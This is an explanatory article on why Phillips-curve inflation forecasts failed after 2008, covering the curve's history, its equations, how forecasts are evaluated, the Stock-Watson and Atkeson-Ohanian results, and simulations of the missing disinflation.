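# Why output-gap Phillips-curve inflation forecasts failed after 2008 and in the COVID-19 recession, and what the failures show

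## What is an output-gap Phillips-curve forecast, and how is one made?

A Phillips curve is an equation that links inflation to slack, meaning idle labour and capacity in the economy. Inflation tends to fall when many people are out of work and factories run below capacity, because firms then have little reason to raise wages or prices quickly, and it tends to rise when workers and capacity are scarce. To make an output-gap Phillips-curve forecast, a forecaster estimates the output gap, which is how far the economy is from its normal level of activity. The forecaster then multiplies the gap by a coefficient taken from past data and adds the result to a starting rate of inflation, with some allowance for events such as a jump in oil prices.

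Furlanetto and Lepetit (2024), in *The Slope of the Phillips Curve*, count such equations among the main tools that central banks and other policy institutions use to forecast inflation. But after the 2008 financial crisis, the equations predicted deflation, a sustained fall in prices, and none came. In 2021, they predicted subdued inflation just before the largest surge in forty years. A forecast of this kind can go wrong in several different ways, and telling them apart requires knowing its parts.

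### From Phillips to the triangle

The curve is named after A. W. Phillips of the London School of Economics. Phillips (1958), in *The Relation between Unemployment and the Rate of Change of Money Wage Rates*, compared unemployment in the United Kingdom with the growth of money wages (wages not adjusted for the cost of living) from 1861 to 1957. He fitted a curve to the years before 1913 and found that it also described most of the later ones. The curve bends sharply. By his equation, wages grow about 2.8 percent a year when unemployment is 2 percent and about 8.7 percent when it is 1 percent, but a fall in unemployment from 6 to 5 percent adds only a quarter of a point to wage growth. Phillips's explanation was that employers short of workers bid wages up fast, while workers resist cuts even when jobs are few. Assuming that productivity grows 2 percent a year, he estimated that prices would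 be stable with unemployment a little under 2.5 percent. He made an exception for years when import prices rose very rapidly, and he called his conclusions tentative.

The American economists Samuelson and Solow (1960) extended the idea from wages to prices in *Analytical Aspects of Anti-Inflation Policy*. They guessed that stable prices in the United States would require 5 to 6 percent unemployment, and that 3 percent unemployment would bring inflation of 4 to 5 percent a year. They called the resulting curve a "menu of choice". Forder, in *Economists on Samuelson and Solow on the Phillips curve*, disputes the charge, often made in textbook histories, that they offered governments a permanent trade-off between inflation and unemployment. He adds that readers in the 1960s did not take the article as a case for inflationary policy. The article supports him at least in part, since Samuelson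 and Solow warned in it that the curve might change shape in the longer run, for reasons that included a possible shift in expectations.

Milton Friedman made expectations central to the Phillips curve in his presidential address to the American Economic Association in December 1967. He argued that Phillips had implicitly assumed that everyone expected stable prices and would go on expecting them whatever happened. Friedman used the term "natural rate" for the level of unemployment that the structure of the labour market would produce by itself. In his account, if the authorities push unemployment below that rate, spending rises, firms hire, and prices go up. Workers then notice that their pay buys less than they expected and ask for larger increases, and unemployment drifts back to where it began, now with higher inflation. Only ever-rising inflation could keep unemployment below the natural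 rate. The reverse case, which is the one that mattered after 2008, is that unemployment held above the natural rate should bring accelerating deflation.

Phelps (1967), in *Phillips Curves, Expectations of Inflation and Optimal Unemployment over Time*, had meanwhile expressed much the same idea in equations. In his model, the curve shifts up by one point for each point of expected inflation, and expected inflation adjusts gradually towards actual inflation. Mankiw and Reis (2018), in *Friedman's Presidential Address in the Evolution of Macroeconomic Thought*, point out that Friedman and Phelps did not cite each other. They also think the most natural reading of Friedman's address is that people base their expectations on recent inflation.

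Inflation in the late 1960s supported the new theory. US unemployment stayed below 4 percent from 1966 to 1970, and inflation rose from under 2 percent in 1963 to 5.5 percent in 1970, exceeding the forecasts of the large econometric models year after year (Gordon 2011, *The History of the Phillips Curve*). In the 1970s inflation and unemployment rose together, which a curve driven by demand alone cannot explain. Economists including Robert Gordon of Northwestern University therefore added supply shocks, which are changes in the price of oil, food or imports that raise inflation while reducing output. Gordon calls the result the "triangle" model because it has three parts: inertia (the effect of past inflation), demand and supply. Most forecasting equations since then have been related to it.

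### The equation and its signs

On the eve of the COVID-19 pandemic, the staff of the US Federal Reserve Board summarised their view of core inflation, which leaves out food and energy, in one line. Peneva, Rudd and Villar (2025), in *Retrospective on the Federal Reserve Board Staff's Inflation Forecast Errors since 2019*, write it as follows:

πₜ = α πₜ₋₁ + (1 − α) π*ₜ₋₁ + β (Uₜ − U*ₜ) + Zₜ + εₜ

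Here πₜ is inflation in the current period. The first two terms on the right are its starting point, a weighted average of last period's inflation, πₜ₋₁, and trend inflation, π*, which is the rate inflation would return to once shocks and slack had faded. The weight α is between 0 and 1. In practice, forecasters use inflation from several past periods because prices adjust slowly.

The gap is the difference between the unemployment rate, Uₜ, and the natural rate, U*ₜ, also known as the NAIRU, at which slack pushes inflation neither up nor down. The slope, β, is the number of percentage points by which inflation changes when the gap changes by one point. A curve with a slope near zero is called flat. Zₜ stands for supply shocks, which for the Fed staff meant changes in the relative prices of energy and imports. It equals zero when those relative prices don't change. The error term, εₜ, covers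 everything else. For instance, a change in what Medicare, the public health insurer for older Americans, pays for treatment can move the price index for medical services without any change in slack.

The type of curve depends on the weight α. When α is 1, trend inflation drops out and expected inflation equals past inflation, so the gap determines the *change* in inflation. This is the accelerationist curve. When α is 0 and the trend is constant, say at 2 percent, the curve is anchored, and the gap determines the *level* of inflation relative to that trend. By 2019 the Fed staff had settled on a stable trend and a small β. Peneva and colleagues concede that the staff did not fully understand why the trend had stopped responding to economic conditions, or why the curve had become so flat.

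Other forecasters measure slack by output instead of unemployment. The output gap is actual output minus potential output, in percent, where potential output is what the economy can produce without putting upward pressure on inflation. Furlanetto and Lepetit use this version:

πₜ = γ πₜ₋₁ + (1 − γ) Eₜπₜ₊₁ + κ (yₜ − y*ₜ) + uₜ

Here Eₜπₜ₊₁ is the inflation people currently expect for the next period, γ has the same role as α, κ is the slope, yₜ − y*ₜ is the output gap, and uₜ represents the supply shocks.

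Slack makes the unemployment gap positive and the output gap negative, so the Phillips curve has a negative slope on the unemployment gap and a positive slope on the output gap. Suppose output is 2 percent below potential for each percentage point of unemployment above the natural rate. An unemployment gap of +4 then corresponds to an output gap of −8, and a slope of −0.5 on the unemployment gap lowers the inflation forecast by 2 percentage points, as does a slope of +0.25 on the output gap.

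The sign of the gap also depends on the estimate of the natural rate. If unemployment is 6 percent, a forecaster who estimates the natural rate at 5 percent calculates a gap of +1 percentage point and lowers the inflation forecast. With the same data and slope, an estimate of 7 percent gives a gap of −1 point and raises the forecast.

### Making the forecast

A forecaster first estimates the gap. Statistical agencies publish unemployment and output, but nobody observes the natural rate or potential output. Friedman said in 1967 that economists had "no method to estimate accurately and readily the natural rate", and they still infer it by judgement, with a model, or by de-trending, which means subtracting a smooth statistical trend from the series. The forecaster has to make a real-time estimate, using only the data available on the day, and later data may change it considerably. If the slope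 is −0.5, an estimate of the natural rate that is one point too low makes the inflation forecast for the coming year half a point too low.

The forecaster then fits the coefficients to past data by regression. Stock and Watson describe a standard version of Gordon's triangle model in *Phillips Curve Inflation Forecasts*. It relates quarterly inflation to inflation in the previous 24 quarters, unemployment in the current and previous four quarters, food, energy and import prices, and two variables for the Nixon-era price controls. The coefficients on past inflation must sum to one, which makes the equation accelerationist by construction. The constant and the unemployment coefficients together imply a natural rate of unemployment, which the equation doesn't include as a separate term. If the constant is 2.5 and the unemployment coefficients sum to −0.5, the natural rate is 5 percent. A forecaster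 who holds the constant fixed therefore assumes a fixed natural rate.

The estimated coefficients depend on the period used to fit them. Gordon reports that the unconstrained coefficients on past inflation summed to 0.40 in US data for 1892–1929, 0.60 for 1929–53 and 1.06 for 1954–80. Inflation behaved much more like an anchored series in the first period and like an accelerationist one in the last. Stock and Watson observe that most of the variation in postwar US data comes from the great inflation and disinflation of the 1970s and 1980s. Those two decades therefore largely determine the coefficients a modern forecaster estimates from a long sample, whether or not people still form their expectations as they did then. The estimated slope can also be distorted because central banks react to the same shocks that move inflation.

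Forecasting next year's inflation also requires a forecast of next year's gap. In the triangle model, Stock and Watson use a separate small equation to project each of unemployment, food and energy inflation, and import inflation from its own past eight quarters. A central bank would normally take the unemployment path from its forecast for the whole economy. Both methods can miss a recession or a boom, and neither helps much with an oil embargo or a pandemic.

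The forecaster then puts the projected gap and shocks into the equation, computes inflation for the next period, uses the result as "past inflation" for the period after that, and repeats. Economists call this an iterated forecast. An error in an early period carries into later ones, in full if the curve is accelerationist and by a shrinking amount if α is below 1. A direct forecast instead regresses inflation a year ahead on current unemployment and recent inflation. It needs no projected gap, but the forecaster implicitly assumes that unemployment will evolve much as it usually did in the sample.

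### Three years of slack

A small example shows how much the forecast depends on the choice of curve. Inflation starts at its trend of 2 percent. A recession then raises unemployment to 9 percent, 4 points above the natural rate of 5 percent, and the gap lasts three years. There are no supply shocks, and the slope is −0.5, so slack takes 4 × 0.5 = 2 points off inflation each year.

The accelerationist curve subtracts those 2 points from the previous year's inflation, so it forecasts 0 percent in the first year, −2 in the second and −4 in the third. The anchored curve subtracts them from the trend of 2 percent, so it forecasts 0 percent in all three years. If the slope is only −0.2, slack subtracts only 0.8 points, and the anchored forecast is 1.2 percent in each year. The table also includes a mixed case, which gives past inflation and the trend a weight of one half each, and a fourth year,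 in which unemployment has returned to the natural rate.

| Curve | Slope | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 (gap closed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerationist | −0.5 | 0.0 | −2.0 | −4.0 | −4.0 |
| Accelerationist | −0.2 | 1.2 | 0.4 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| Mixed (α = 0.5) | −0.5 | 0.0 | −1.0 | −1.5 | 0.25 |
| Anchored | −0.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.0 |
| Anchored | −0.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 2.0 |

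In the first year, the forecast depends on the curve's slope but not its type. A short recession therefore tells a forecaster almost nothing about which curve is right, while in a long one the forecasts end up several percentage points apart. Once the output gap closes, the anchored curve predicts that inflation will return immediately to 2 percent, but the accelerationist curve predicts that it will stay at −4 percent until a period of output above potential raises it.

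Mistakes about the natural rate grow in the same way. If the natural rate is actually 6 percent rather than 5, the true gap is 3 points. With a slope of −0.5, the anchored forecast is then too low by 0.5 points every year, while the accelerationist forecast is too low by 0.5 points in the first year, 1.0 in the second and 1.5 in the third.

### Conditional and unconditional forecasts

A forecast can miss because the equation is wrong or because the numbers put into it are wrong. Economists separate the two by rerunning the equation with hindsight. An unconditional forecast uses only what the forecaster knew or projected at the time. For example, according to Peneva and colleagues, the Fed staff based their March 2021 inflation projection on a path in which unemployment fell to 2.7 percent in 2023. A conditional forecast instead uses the actual later path of unemployment, and sometimes of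 oil and import prices too. Any error that remains when the inputs are right is specification error, meaning the equation itself is wrong or incomplete.

With the anchored curve and its slope of −0.2, a forecaster who projects an unemployment gap of 4 points predicts inflation of 1.2 percent. If the gap turns out to be 2 points and inflation 1.5 percent, the forecast was 0.3 points too low. Given the true gap, the equation would have predicted 1.6 percent. The wrong unemployment projection therefore made the forecast 0.4 points lower, while the equation itself was 0.1 points too high. A forecast can thus fail even when its Phillips curve is nearly right, or succeed by luck because two errors cancel.

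Conditional forecasts can look impressive over long spans. In *The Phillips Curve is Alive and Well*, Gordon fitted his coefficients to data up to 1996, then simulated the next sixteen years of inflation using actual unemployment figures but no actual inflation figures from those years. The simulation came within half a percentage point of the inflation rate in early 2013. A forecaster in 1996 could not have done this, because it required sixteen years of future unemployment figures. The exercise tests the equation but shows little about how accurate a forecast made at the time could have been.

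Even with hindsight, it can be hard to tell whether bad inputs or a bad equation caused a forecast to fail, because the gap depends on the natural rate of unemployment, which must be estimated, as well as on actual unemployment. In 1994–95, simulations with Gordon's model began to predict too much inflation, although he had supplied the true unemployment figures. He attributed the error to his assumption of a nearly fixed natural rate, which he regarded as a poor choice of data and not a flaw in the model. Letting the natural rate fall after 1990 removed the error. But he had estimated the new natural rate from inflation itself, and he grants that it explained the low inflation of the 1990s only "in a mechanical way". A natural rate that changes whenever the equation's forecasts are wrong can absorb almost any specification error, so a good fit obtained this way is weak evidence that the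 equation was right.

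## How well did these forecasts do before 2008?

From the mid-1960s to about 1990, Phillips-curve forecasts of US inflation were usually more accurate than forecasts made from past inflation alone. Their advantage shrank in the 1980s, and in 2001 two economists showed that since 1984 they had been no more accurate than assuming that inflation over the next year would equal inflation over the last. The tests behind these findings were designed to prevent forecasters from adjusting an equation after it had forecast badly, as Gordon did when he adjusted his natural rate in the 1990s.

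### Testing a forecast on past data

An equation that fits the past well may still forecast badly. In 1995 Stephen Cecchetti tested 18 predictors of US inflation and found almost no connection between how well each one fitted the data used to estimate it and how well it forecast afterwards. Economists therefore prefer a pseudo out-of-sample test. The researcher estimates the equation using only data up to, say, the end of 1984, forecasts inflation for 1985 and records the error, then moves forward one quarter and repeats the process until the data end. Each new estimate can use all the data available at that date (recursive estimation) or only a recent window, often ten years (rolling estimation). A rolling window lets the coefficients adapt faster but makes them less precise.

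The test is "pseudo" because the researcher knows what happened next and may have chosen the equation with that in mind. Many researchers also use revised statistics that nobody had at the time. Using real-time data removes the second advantage, but only forecasts recorded at the time are free of both.

The usual measure of accuracy is the root mean squared error, or RMSE. For n forecasts it is

RMSE = √[(1/n) Σ (actual inflation − forecast)²]

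Squaring the errors gives large misses extra weight. For example, errors of 0.5, −0.5 and 2 percentage points have an average size of 1 point but an RMSE of 1.22 points.

An RMSE means little without a benchmark. If inflation stays between 2 and 3 percent for a decade, forecasting 2.5 percent every year will produce a low RMSE. Researchers therefore divide the RMSE of a Phillips curve by that of a simple forecast that ignores slack. A ratio below 1 means that the Phillips curve was more accurate. Two common benchmarks are an autoregression, which predicts inflation from its own recent values, and the naive forecast that inflation will not change. A weak benchmark can make a Phillips curve look better than it is, and much of the disagreement in this literature comes from the choice of benchmark.

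### The early successes

In their 2008 survey, Stock and Watson compared the triangle model and a simpler unemployment equation with an autoregression. Both Phillips curves forecast inflation better than the autoregression for almost all of 1965–90. The main exception was around 1986, when oil prices fell temporarily. They did best in the early 1980s, when unemployment jumped and inflation fell steeply. David Stockton and James Glassman had reported in 1987 that two-year-ahead forecasts from a version of Gordon's model had errors 20 percent smaller than an autoregression's over 1977–84. Models based on the money supply, the main alternative at the time, did worse than the autoregression.

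In 1999, Stock and Watson published a large test in which they forecast consumer price inflation one year ahead with 168 economic indicators, one at a time. Eighty-five of the indicators measured real activity, such as industrial production and unemployment. The root mean squared error of the forecast based on unemployment was 11 percent lower than that of an autoregression, which uses only past inflation, in 1970–83, but 1 percent higher in 1984–96.

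Stock and Watson also tried a broader measure of slack, replacing unemployment with an index of the common movement in the 85 activity series. The Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago has published a version of this index since January 2001. Forecasts using the index beat both the autoregression and the single-indicator Phillips curves in both periods, though only slightly in the second. In 1999 it was therefore reasonable to think that activity still helped predict inflation and that unemployment had just become a poor measure of activity.

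### Atkeson and Ohanian's challenge

*Are Phillips Curves Useful for Forecasting Inflation?* (Atkeson and Ohanian, 2001) used the naive forecast as the benchmark instead of the autoregression, and tested three kinds of Phillips curve against it over 1984–99. *Can the Phillips Curve Help Forecast Inflation?* (Lansing, 2002) describes the simplest as a regression of the change in inflation over four quarters on unemployment and a constant. The second added earlier values of inflation and unemployment, and the third used the broad activity index.

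Atkeson and Ohanian varied the number of lags and tried three price indexes, for 264 specifications in all. The RMSE ranged from 0.99 to 1.94 times that of the naive forecast, so the best Phillips curve reduced the error by 1 percent and the worst nearly doubled it. The models predicted changes in inflation no better than a coin flip.

The slope had changed. Clement (2001), in *The Magic's Gone*, a summary of the study for the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, gives an example. With unemployment at 4 percent, the line fitted to 1960–83 implied that inflation would rise by about 1 percentage point over the following year, while the line fitted to 1984–99 implied a rise of only a quarter of a point. A forecaster in the 1990s who estimated the equation on all the data since 1960 would have used a slope that was too steep for that decade. Lansing estimated the same regression over successive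 15-year windows and obtained slopes from −1.17 to +0.05, although the Phillips curve implies a negative slope.

Atkeson and Ohanian then applied the test to the Greenbook, the forecast that Federal Reserve staff prepare for policy meetings. Over 1984–96 its errors were 1.01 times those of the naive forecast. The forecasts were recorded at the time, so hindsight could not have helped the staff. But the staff combined several models with their own judgement, so this is not a clean test of the Phillips curve. Atkeson and Ohanian concluded that economists should stop looking for another forecasting model of this kind.

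### How far the result depends on the period

Other economists soon confirmed the result for the years after 1984 but found that it did not hold for earlier years. Christopher Sims showed in 2002 that the naive forecast did badly in 1979–83, when inflation was changing fast. Jonas Fisher, Chin Liu and Ruilin Zhou of the Chicago Fed found that Phillips curves beat the naive forecast in 1977–84. In 1993–2000, the Phillips curve was better for core PCE inflation and the naive forecast was better for core CPI inflation.

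Fisher, Liu and Zhou raised two further objections. Their Phillips curves predicted the direction of change in inflation correctly 60 to 70 percent of the time, and a central bank deciding whether to raise interest rates may care more about direction than the exact figure. Their Phillips curves also consistently beat the naive forecast two years ahead. This second finding is fragile, because Stock and Watson found the opposite for 1984–2004 using a different price index and estimating coefficients on all the available data instead of a 15-year window.

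The samples were also small. In 2006 Todd Clark and Michael McCracken ran simulations which suggested that much of the poor record could have arisen by chance even if the Phillips curve was stable. One reason, according to Stock and Watson, is that full-year inflation forecasts made in neighbouring quarters overlap, so 1990–2003 contains only 14 separate ones. But Barbara Rossi and Tatevik Sekhposyan, using a different test, found that predictive power fell sharply after 1984, and Stock and Watson did not settle the disagreement.

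These objections weaken Atkeson and Ohanian's advice more than their finding. The years 1984–99 included only one US recession, a mild one, so their test could show that slack added little to forecasts in calm times, but it could show almost nothing about forecasts in a deep slump.

Other studies strengthened the case against the forecasts. Cecchetti, Rita Chu and Charles Steindel used the actual later values of unemployment and other indicators in their equations, but the forecasts were still typically less accurate than an autoregression's at a one-year horizon. Bad projections of unemployment therefore cannot explain the whole failure. Orphanides and van Norden (2005) found in *The Reliability of Inflation Forecasts Based on Output Gap Estimates in Real Time* that the apparent predictive power of output gaps was "mostly illusory" once they used only the estimates available at the time.

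### Easier to forecast, harder to improve on

In *Why Has U.S. Inflation Become Harder to Forecast?*, Stock and Watson (2007) distinguished two developments that were often treated as one in the debate. They forecast inflation in the GDP price index, which covers everything the economy produces, and compared 1970–83 with 1984–2004. The table gives the RMSE of their one-year forecasts in percentage points, calculated from their published ratios.

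| Forecast | 1970–83 | 1984–2004 |
|---|---|---|
| Autoregression | 1.89 | 0.62 |
| Naive (last year's inflation) | 1.95 | 0.58 |
| Phillips curve with unemployment | 1.77 | 0.75 |
| Phillips curve with unemployment gap | 1.87 | 0.84 |
| Phillips curve with capacity utilisation | 1.68 | 0.72 |

Every method became much more accurate because inflation had become less volatile. The typical error of the Phillips curve with unemployment fell by more than half, so a forecaster who looked only at that method's errors would have thought it was working better than ever. But the naive forecast's error fell by 70 percent, which moved it from last place to first.

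For the fourth row, Stock and Watson calculated the gap from a slowly changing trend in unemployment, using only earlier data, so the implied natural rate could drift. After 1984 this forecast was worse than the one with a fixed natural rate. The result bears on a common defence of the Phillips curve, that it failed because the natural rate had moved.

Part of the explanation is that recessions and booms had become smaller, so changes in slack accounted for less of the movement in inflation. Another part is that the relation between inflation and its own past had changed, which harms forecasts from a Phillips curve that includes past inflation as much as those from an autoregression. It was harder to establish whether the effect of slack had also weakened. In one version of the equation, the estimated coefficient on the unemployment gap shrank from −0.37 before 1984 to −0.10 afterwards, but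 the estimates were so imprecise that Stock and Watson could not reject the hypothesis that the coefficient had stayed the same.

### The UC-SV model

To describe how inflation had changed, Stock and Watson built a model that contains no measure of slack at all. They called it the unobserved components model with stochastic volatility, or UC-SV, and it became the benchmark that later Phillips curves had to beat. It starts by dividing inflation into two parts that nobody observes separately:

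πₜ = τₜ + ηₜ

Here τₜ is trend inflation and ηₜ is a temporary disturbance, such as a jump in petrol prices that affects inflation for one quarter only. The trend moves by a random step each quarter:

τₜ = τₜ₋₁ + εₜ

Because the steps are random, the best forecast for every future quarter is today's estimate of the trend. The forecaster has to decide how much of the latest surprise reflects a change in the trend. Most of the surprise will probably last if the trend usually moves a lot and temporary disturbances are small, but most of it will probably disappear if the trend is steady.

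When the typical sizes of the two shocks are constant, a simple rule gives the answer:

new trend estimate = old estimate + (1 − θ) × (actual inflation − old estimate)

θ lies between 0 and 1 and is higher when the trend is steadier. Suppose the estimated trend is 2 percent and actual inflation is 4 percent. The forecast then rises to 3.5 percent if θ is 0.25, roughly its value for 1970–83, but only to 2.7 percent if θ is 0.65, roughly its value for 1984–2004.

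The last step is to let the typical sizes of the shocks change over time, which is what "stochastic volatility" means. The logarithm of each variance follows its own random walk:

ln σ²(η)ₜ = ln σ²(η)ₜ₋₁ + ν(η)ₜ

ln σ²(ε)ₜ = ln σ²(ε)ₜ₋₁ + ν(ε)ₜ

A run of large, lasting changes in inflation raises the estimated variance of the trend, and the forecast then responds more strongly to new data. It responds less after a long period of stable inflation. A single parameter, which Stock and Watson set in advance, controls how quickly the variances can change.

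They estimated that the standard deviation of the quarterly trend shock was about 0.5 percentage points from the mid-1950s to 1970, nearly 1.5 points from 1970 to 1983, and less than 0.2 points after 1990. The temporary shocks stayed about the same size throughout. By 2004 the implied θ was about 0.85, so a 2-point surprise would have moved the forecast by only 0.3 points.

The model also explains why Atkeson and Ohanian's naive forecast worked when it did. That forecast gives each of the last four quarters a weight of 0.25. With θ = 0.65, the UC-SV rule gives them weights of about 0.35, 0.23, 0.15 and 0.10, which usually leads to a similar forecast. With θ = 0.25, the latest quarter alone gets 0.75, so in the 1970s a four-quarter average reacted far too slowly. The naive forecast suited one particular period, and Stock and Watson thought it imprudent to rely on any rule with fixed weights.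 The UC-SV model did well in both periods, although they had chosen its one parameter using the full data, which gave it a small advantage over a true real-time forecast.

### Useful in episodes

In 2008 Stock and Watson used the new benchmark to test 192 forecasting procedures on five measures of US inflation. The table shows some of their results for CPI inflation one year ahead. The first row gives the RMSE of the UC-SV model in percentage points, and the other rows give RMSEs as ratios to it.

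| Forecast | 1968–76 | 1977–84 | 1985–92 | 1993–2000 | 2001–07 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UC-SV (RMSE, points) | 1.99 | 2.35 | 1.39 | 0.68 | 1.05 |
| Naive | 1.23 | 1.12 | 1.00 | 1.10 | 1.14 |
| Autoregression | 1.09 | 1.05 | 1.12 | 1.03 | 1.39 |
| Phillips curve with unemployment | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| Triangle model | n/a | 0.94 | 1.11 | 1.14 | 1.11 |
| Average of activity-based forecasts | 0.97 | 0.86 | 0.96 | 1.11 | 1.30 |

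The two poor results for the unemployment equation after 1992 have different causes. In 1993–2000 the autoregression did almost as well as the UC-SV model, so adding unemployment caused the poor result. Unemployment fell to its lowest level in thirty years, and the equation predicted a rise in inflation that did not come, probably because productivity was growing faster than the statistics then showed. In 2001–07 the autoregression was 39 percent worse than the UC-SV model and adding unemployment made it slightly better, so the errors came mainly from how the equation used past inflation.

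The swings were even larger for core CPI inflation, where the unemployment equation's ratio rose from 0.83 in 1985–92 to 1.92 in 1993–2000. The benchmark's RMSE in the later period was only 0.31 points, so despite the high ratio, the Phillips curve was typically wrong by about 0.6 points.

Stock and Watson found that Phillips curves forecast relatively well in the early 1980s, the early 1990s and around 1999, and relatively badly around 1985 and in the mid-1990s. The size of the unemployment gap was the best predictor of their success. They clearly beat the UC-SV model when unemployment was more than about 1.5 percentage points above or below the natural rate, but did worse when it was closer. The choice of activity measure mattered less, because forecasts using different measures tended to succeed and fail together.

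This pattern would reconcile Atkeson and Ohanian's finding with the success of the early 1980s. Slack has little effect on inflation when unemployment is near the natural rate, so estimating that effect adds more error than information, but the effect is large enough to be worth estimating when unemployment is far from that rate. However, the pattern was clear only with two-sided gaps, which use data from after the forecast date as well as before it. Forecasters don't have the later data, and Stock and Watson said the pattern could not yet improve actual forecasts. They developed the idea further in 2010 with a "recession gap".

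A fairer test uses only what a forecaster could have known at the time. In *Do Phillips Curves Conditionally Help to Forecast Inflation?*, Dotsey, Fujita and Stark (2018) applied a method developed by Raffaella Giacomini and Halbert White. It tests whether information available when two forecasts were made, such as the state of the economy, predicts which will be more accurate. The Phillips curves were usually less accurate than forecasts from past inflation alone, and with some exceptions this remained true when the comparison took the state of the economy into account. Any improvement tended to come when the economy was weak, not when it was strong, and it disappeared after 1984.

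In a 2015 working paper, Dotsey and colleagues put more weight on the cases in which conditioning on the state of the economy improved the Phillips curve's performance. The published results are less encouraging, and they limit what can be concluded from Stock and Watson's pattern. The evidence for using slack to forecast inflation in a downturn comes largely from recessions before 1984. The only two recessions between then and the crisis, in 1990–91 and 2001, were too mild to provide strong evidence either way.

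### What a forecaster could have known in 2007

At the end of 2007, a careful forecaster had good reason to expect inflation to stay near its recent trend, and little reason to adjust that forecast for a small output gap. The forecaster could also have seen that the trend had become very steady. Using data up to that year, Marie Diron and Benoît Mojon showed that, since 1995, a constant forecast of 2 percent would have beaten both the naive forecast and an autoregression at predicting core PCE inflation two years ahead. They chose 2 percent with hindsight, but the result suggested that inflation was returning to a fixed level, as it would with an anchored Phillips curve.

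To consider a deep recession, Stock and Watson imagined a forecaster who learns that unemployment is about to jump by 2 percentage points. By the formal evidence of the previous two decades, the forecaster should ignore the news, but they suspected that most practitioners would lower their inflation forecasts anyway, and they thought this might be justified. The record gave little guidance on how far to lower them. In Lansing's rolling regressions, the estimated effect of 2 extra points of unemployment on inflation over a year ranged from a 2.3-point fall with the steepest slope to a 0.1-point rise with the flattest. The steep slopes came from samples that included the 1970s, when trend inflation moved several times as much from quarter to quarter as it did in 2007.

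## What did the models predict after the 2008 crisis, and what happened?

By the end of 2009, unemployment had risen by about 5 percentage points, more than double the 2-point jump in Stock and Watson's hypothetical forecasting example. An accelerationist Phillips curve fitted to pre-crisis data predicts that a rise of that size would push core inflation below −4 percent by the end of 2010. Core inflation actually fell by less than 2 points and stayed positive. Economists came to call the gap between the prediction and the outcome the missing disinflation.

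### Unemployment and inflation after 2007

The table shows the US unemployment rate in the fourth quarter of each year and inflation over the four quarters ending then, both in percent. The figures through 2010 come from the Federal Reserve (2011), which published them early that year. The last row, for 2011, is the range most Fed policymakers expected that November, as the financial news agency MNI (2011) reported.

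| Year | Unemployment | Core PCE inflation | Total PCE inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 4.8 | 2.4 | 3.5 |
| 2008 | 6.9 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| 2009 | 10.0 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| 2010 | 9.6 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| 2011 | 9.0–9.1 | 1.8–1.9 | 2.7–2.9 |

The policymakers expected unemployment of 8.5 to 8.7 percent and core inflation of 1.5 to 2.0 percent at the end of 2012. Unemployment was a little under 8 percent, and core inflation was within their range.

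Total inflation was more erratic than core inflation because of energy prices, which fell at an annual rate of 64 percent in the last quarter of 2008. Kocherlakota, in *Monetary Policy Renormalization*, reports that the total PCE index fell 0.5 percent over the year to September 2009, while the core index rose 1.3 percent. The United States therefore had a short period of falling prices, but it was caused by oil rather than by the Phillips-curve mechanism.

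The rebound in inflation in 2011 is as hard to reconcile with an accelerationist Phillips curve as the small fall before it. Unemployment was still at least 3 percentage points above the 5.2 to 6.0 percent that policymakers considered normal in the long run, so the curve implied that inflation would keep falling, but core inflation more than doubled.

### The simulated deflation

The best-known estimate of the miss comes from Ball and Mazumder (2011), in *Inflation Dynamics and the Great Recession*. They used a bare accelerationist curve in which expected inflation is the average of the last four quarters:

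πₜ = ¼ (πₜ₋₁ + πₜ₋₂ + πₜ₋₃ + πₜ₋₄) + β (Uₜ − U*ₜ) + εₜ

They took the natural rate, U*, from the Congressional Budget Office, which put it at 5.0 percent in 2007 and 5.2 percent in 2009. They fitted the equation to core CPI inflation for 1960–2007 and got a slope of −0.47. They then forecast inflation for 2008–10 using the actual unemployment rate in those years. For past inflation, they used actual data through the end of 2007 and the equation's own forecasts after that.

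By the last quarter of 2010, core CPI inflation had fallen to 0.6 percent from 2.3 percent at the end of 2007, a drop of 1.7 points. The simulation using unemployment gave four-quarter core inflation of −4.3 percent, a drop of 6.6 points, about four times the actual one. The simulation using the output gap, with a slope of 0.26, gave −3.3 percent.

Even a slope of only −0.47 leads to predicted deflation because the first term of the equation carries every past effect of slack forward. One quarter of unemployment 1 point above the natural rate lowers inflation by 0.47 points in that quarter. In each of the next four quarters, that lower inflation enters expected inflation with a weight of 1/4, which lowers inflation again, and so on. The effect shrinks but settles permanently at 0.4 times the slope, because the four lags have an average length of 2.5 quarters and 1/2.5 is 0.4. A gap of 1 point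 that lasts a full year therefore lowers inflation permanently by 4 × 0.4 × 0.47, or about 0.75 points.

Unemployment exceeded the natural rate by an average of about 0.8 points in 2008, 4.1 in 2009 and 4.4 in 2010. These gaps add up to 9.3 points, enough in the equation to lower inflation permanently by about 7 points. The next table applies the equation to rounded unemployment figures, so it ends at −4.4 instead of −4.3. The third column uses the same slope but holds expected inflation at 2.3 percent.

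| Year | Accelerationist | Anchored at 2.3 percent | Actual core CPI inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| 2009 | −1.0 | 0.4 | 1.7 |
| 2010 | −4.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

The two curves match in 2008 and are 4.6 points apart two years later. The anchored column is only an illustration, because Ball and Mazumder estimated the slope assuming an accelerationist curve. The anchored column also shows inflation falling much too early, in 2009.

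The −4.3 percent figure is a conditional forecast made in 2011 using actual unemployment, not a forecast issued in real time. Poor projections of unemployment therefore cannot explain its error.

### Forecasts issued at the time

Some models did predict deflation in real time, though a much milder one. *The Risk of Deflation* (Williams, 2009), published in March 2009, gave forecasts from two Phillips curves. Williams was then research director of the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco. Both curves used unemployment forecasts from the Survey of Professional Forecasters (SPF), a quarterly poll of economists.

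The first curve, which he called unanchored, was accelerationist in spirit, and he estimated it on data for 1961–2008. It forecast core PCE inflation of −0.8 percent in 2010 and put the probability of deflation that year at 85 percent. He estimated the second curve only on data since 1993. It has anchored expectations, and inflation responds to the *change* in unemployment instead of its level, so inflation can recover as soon as unemployment stops rising. This curve put the probability of deflation at 3 percent.

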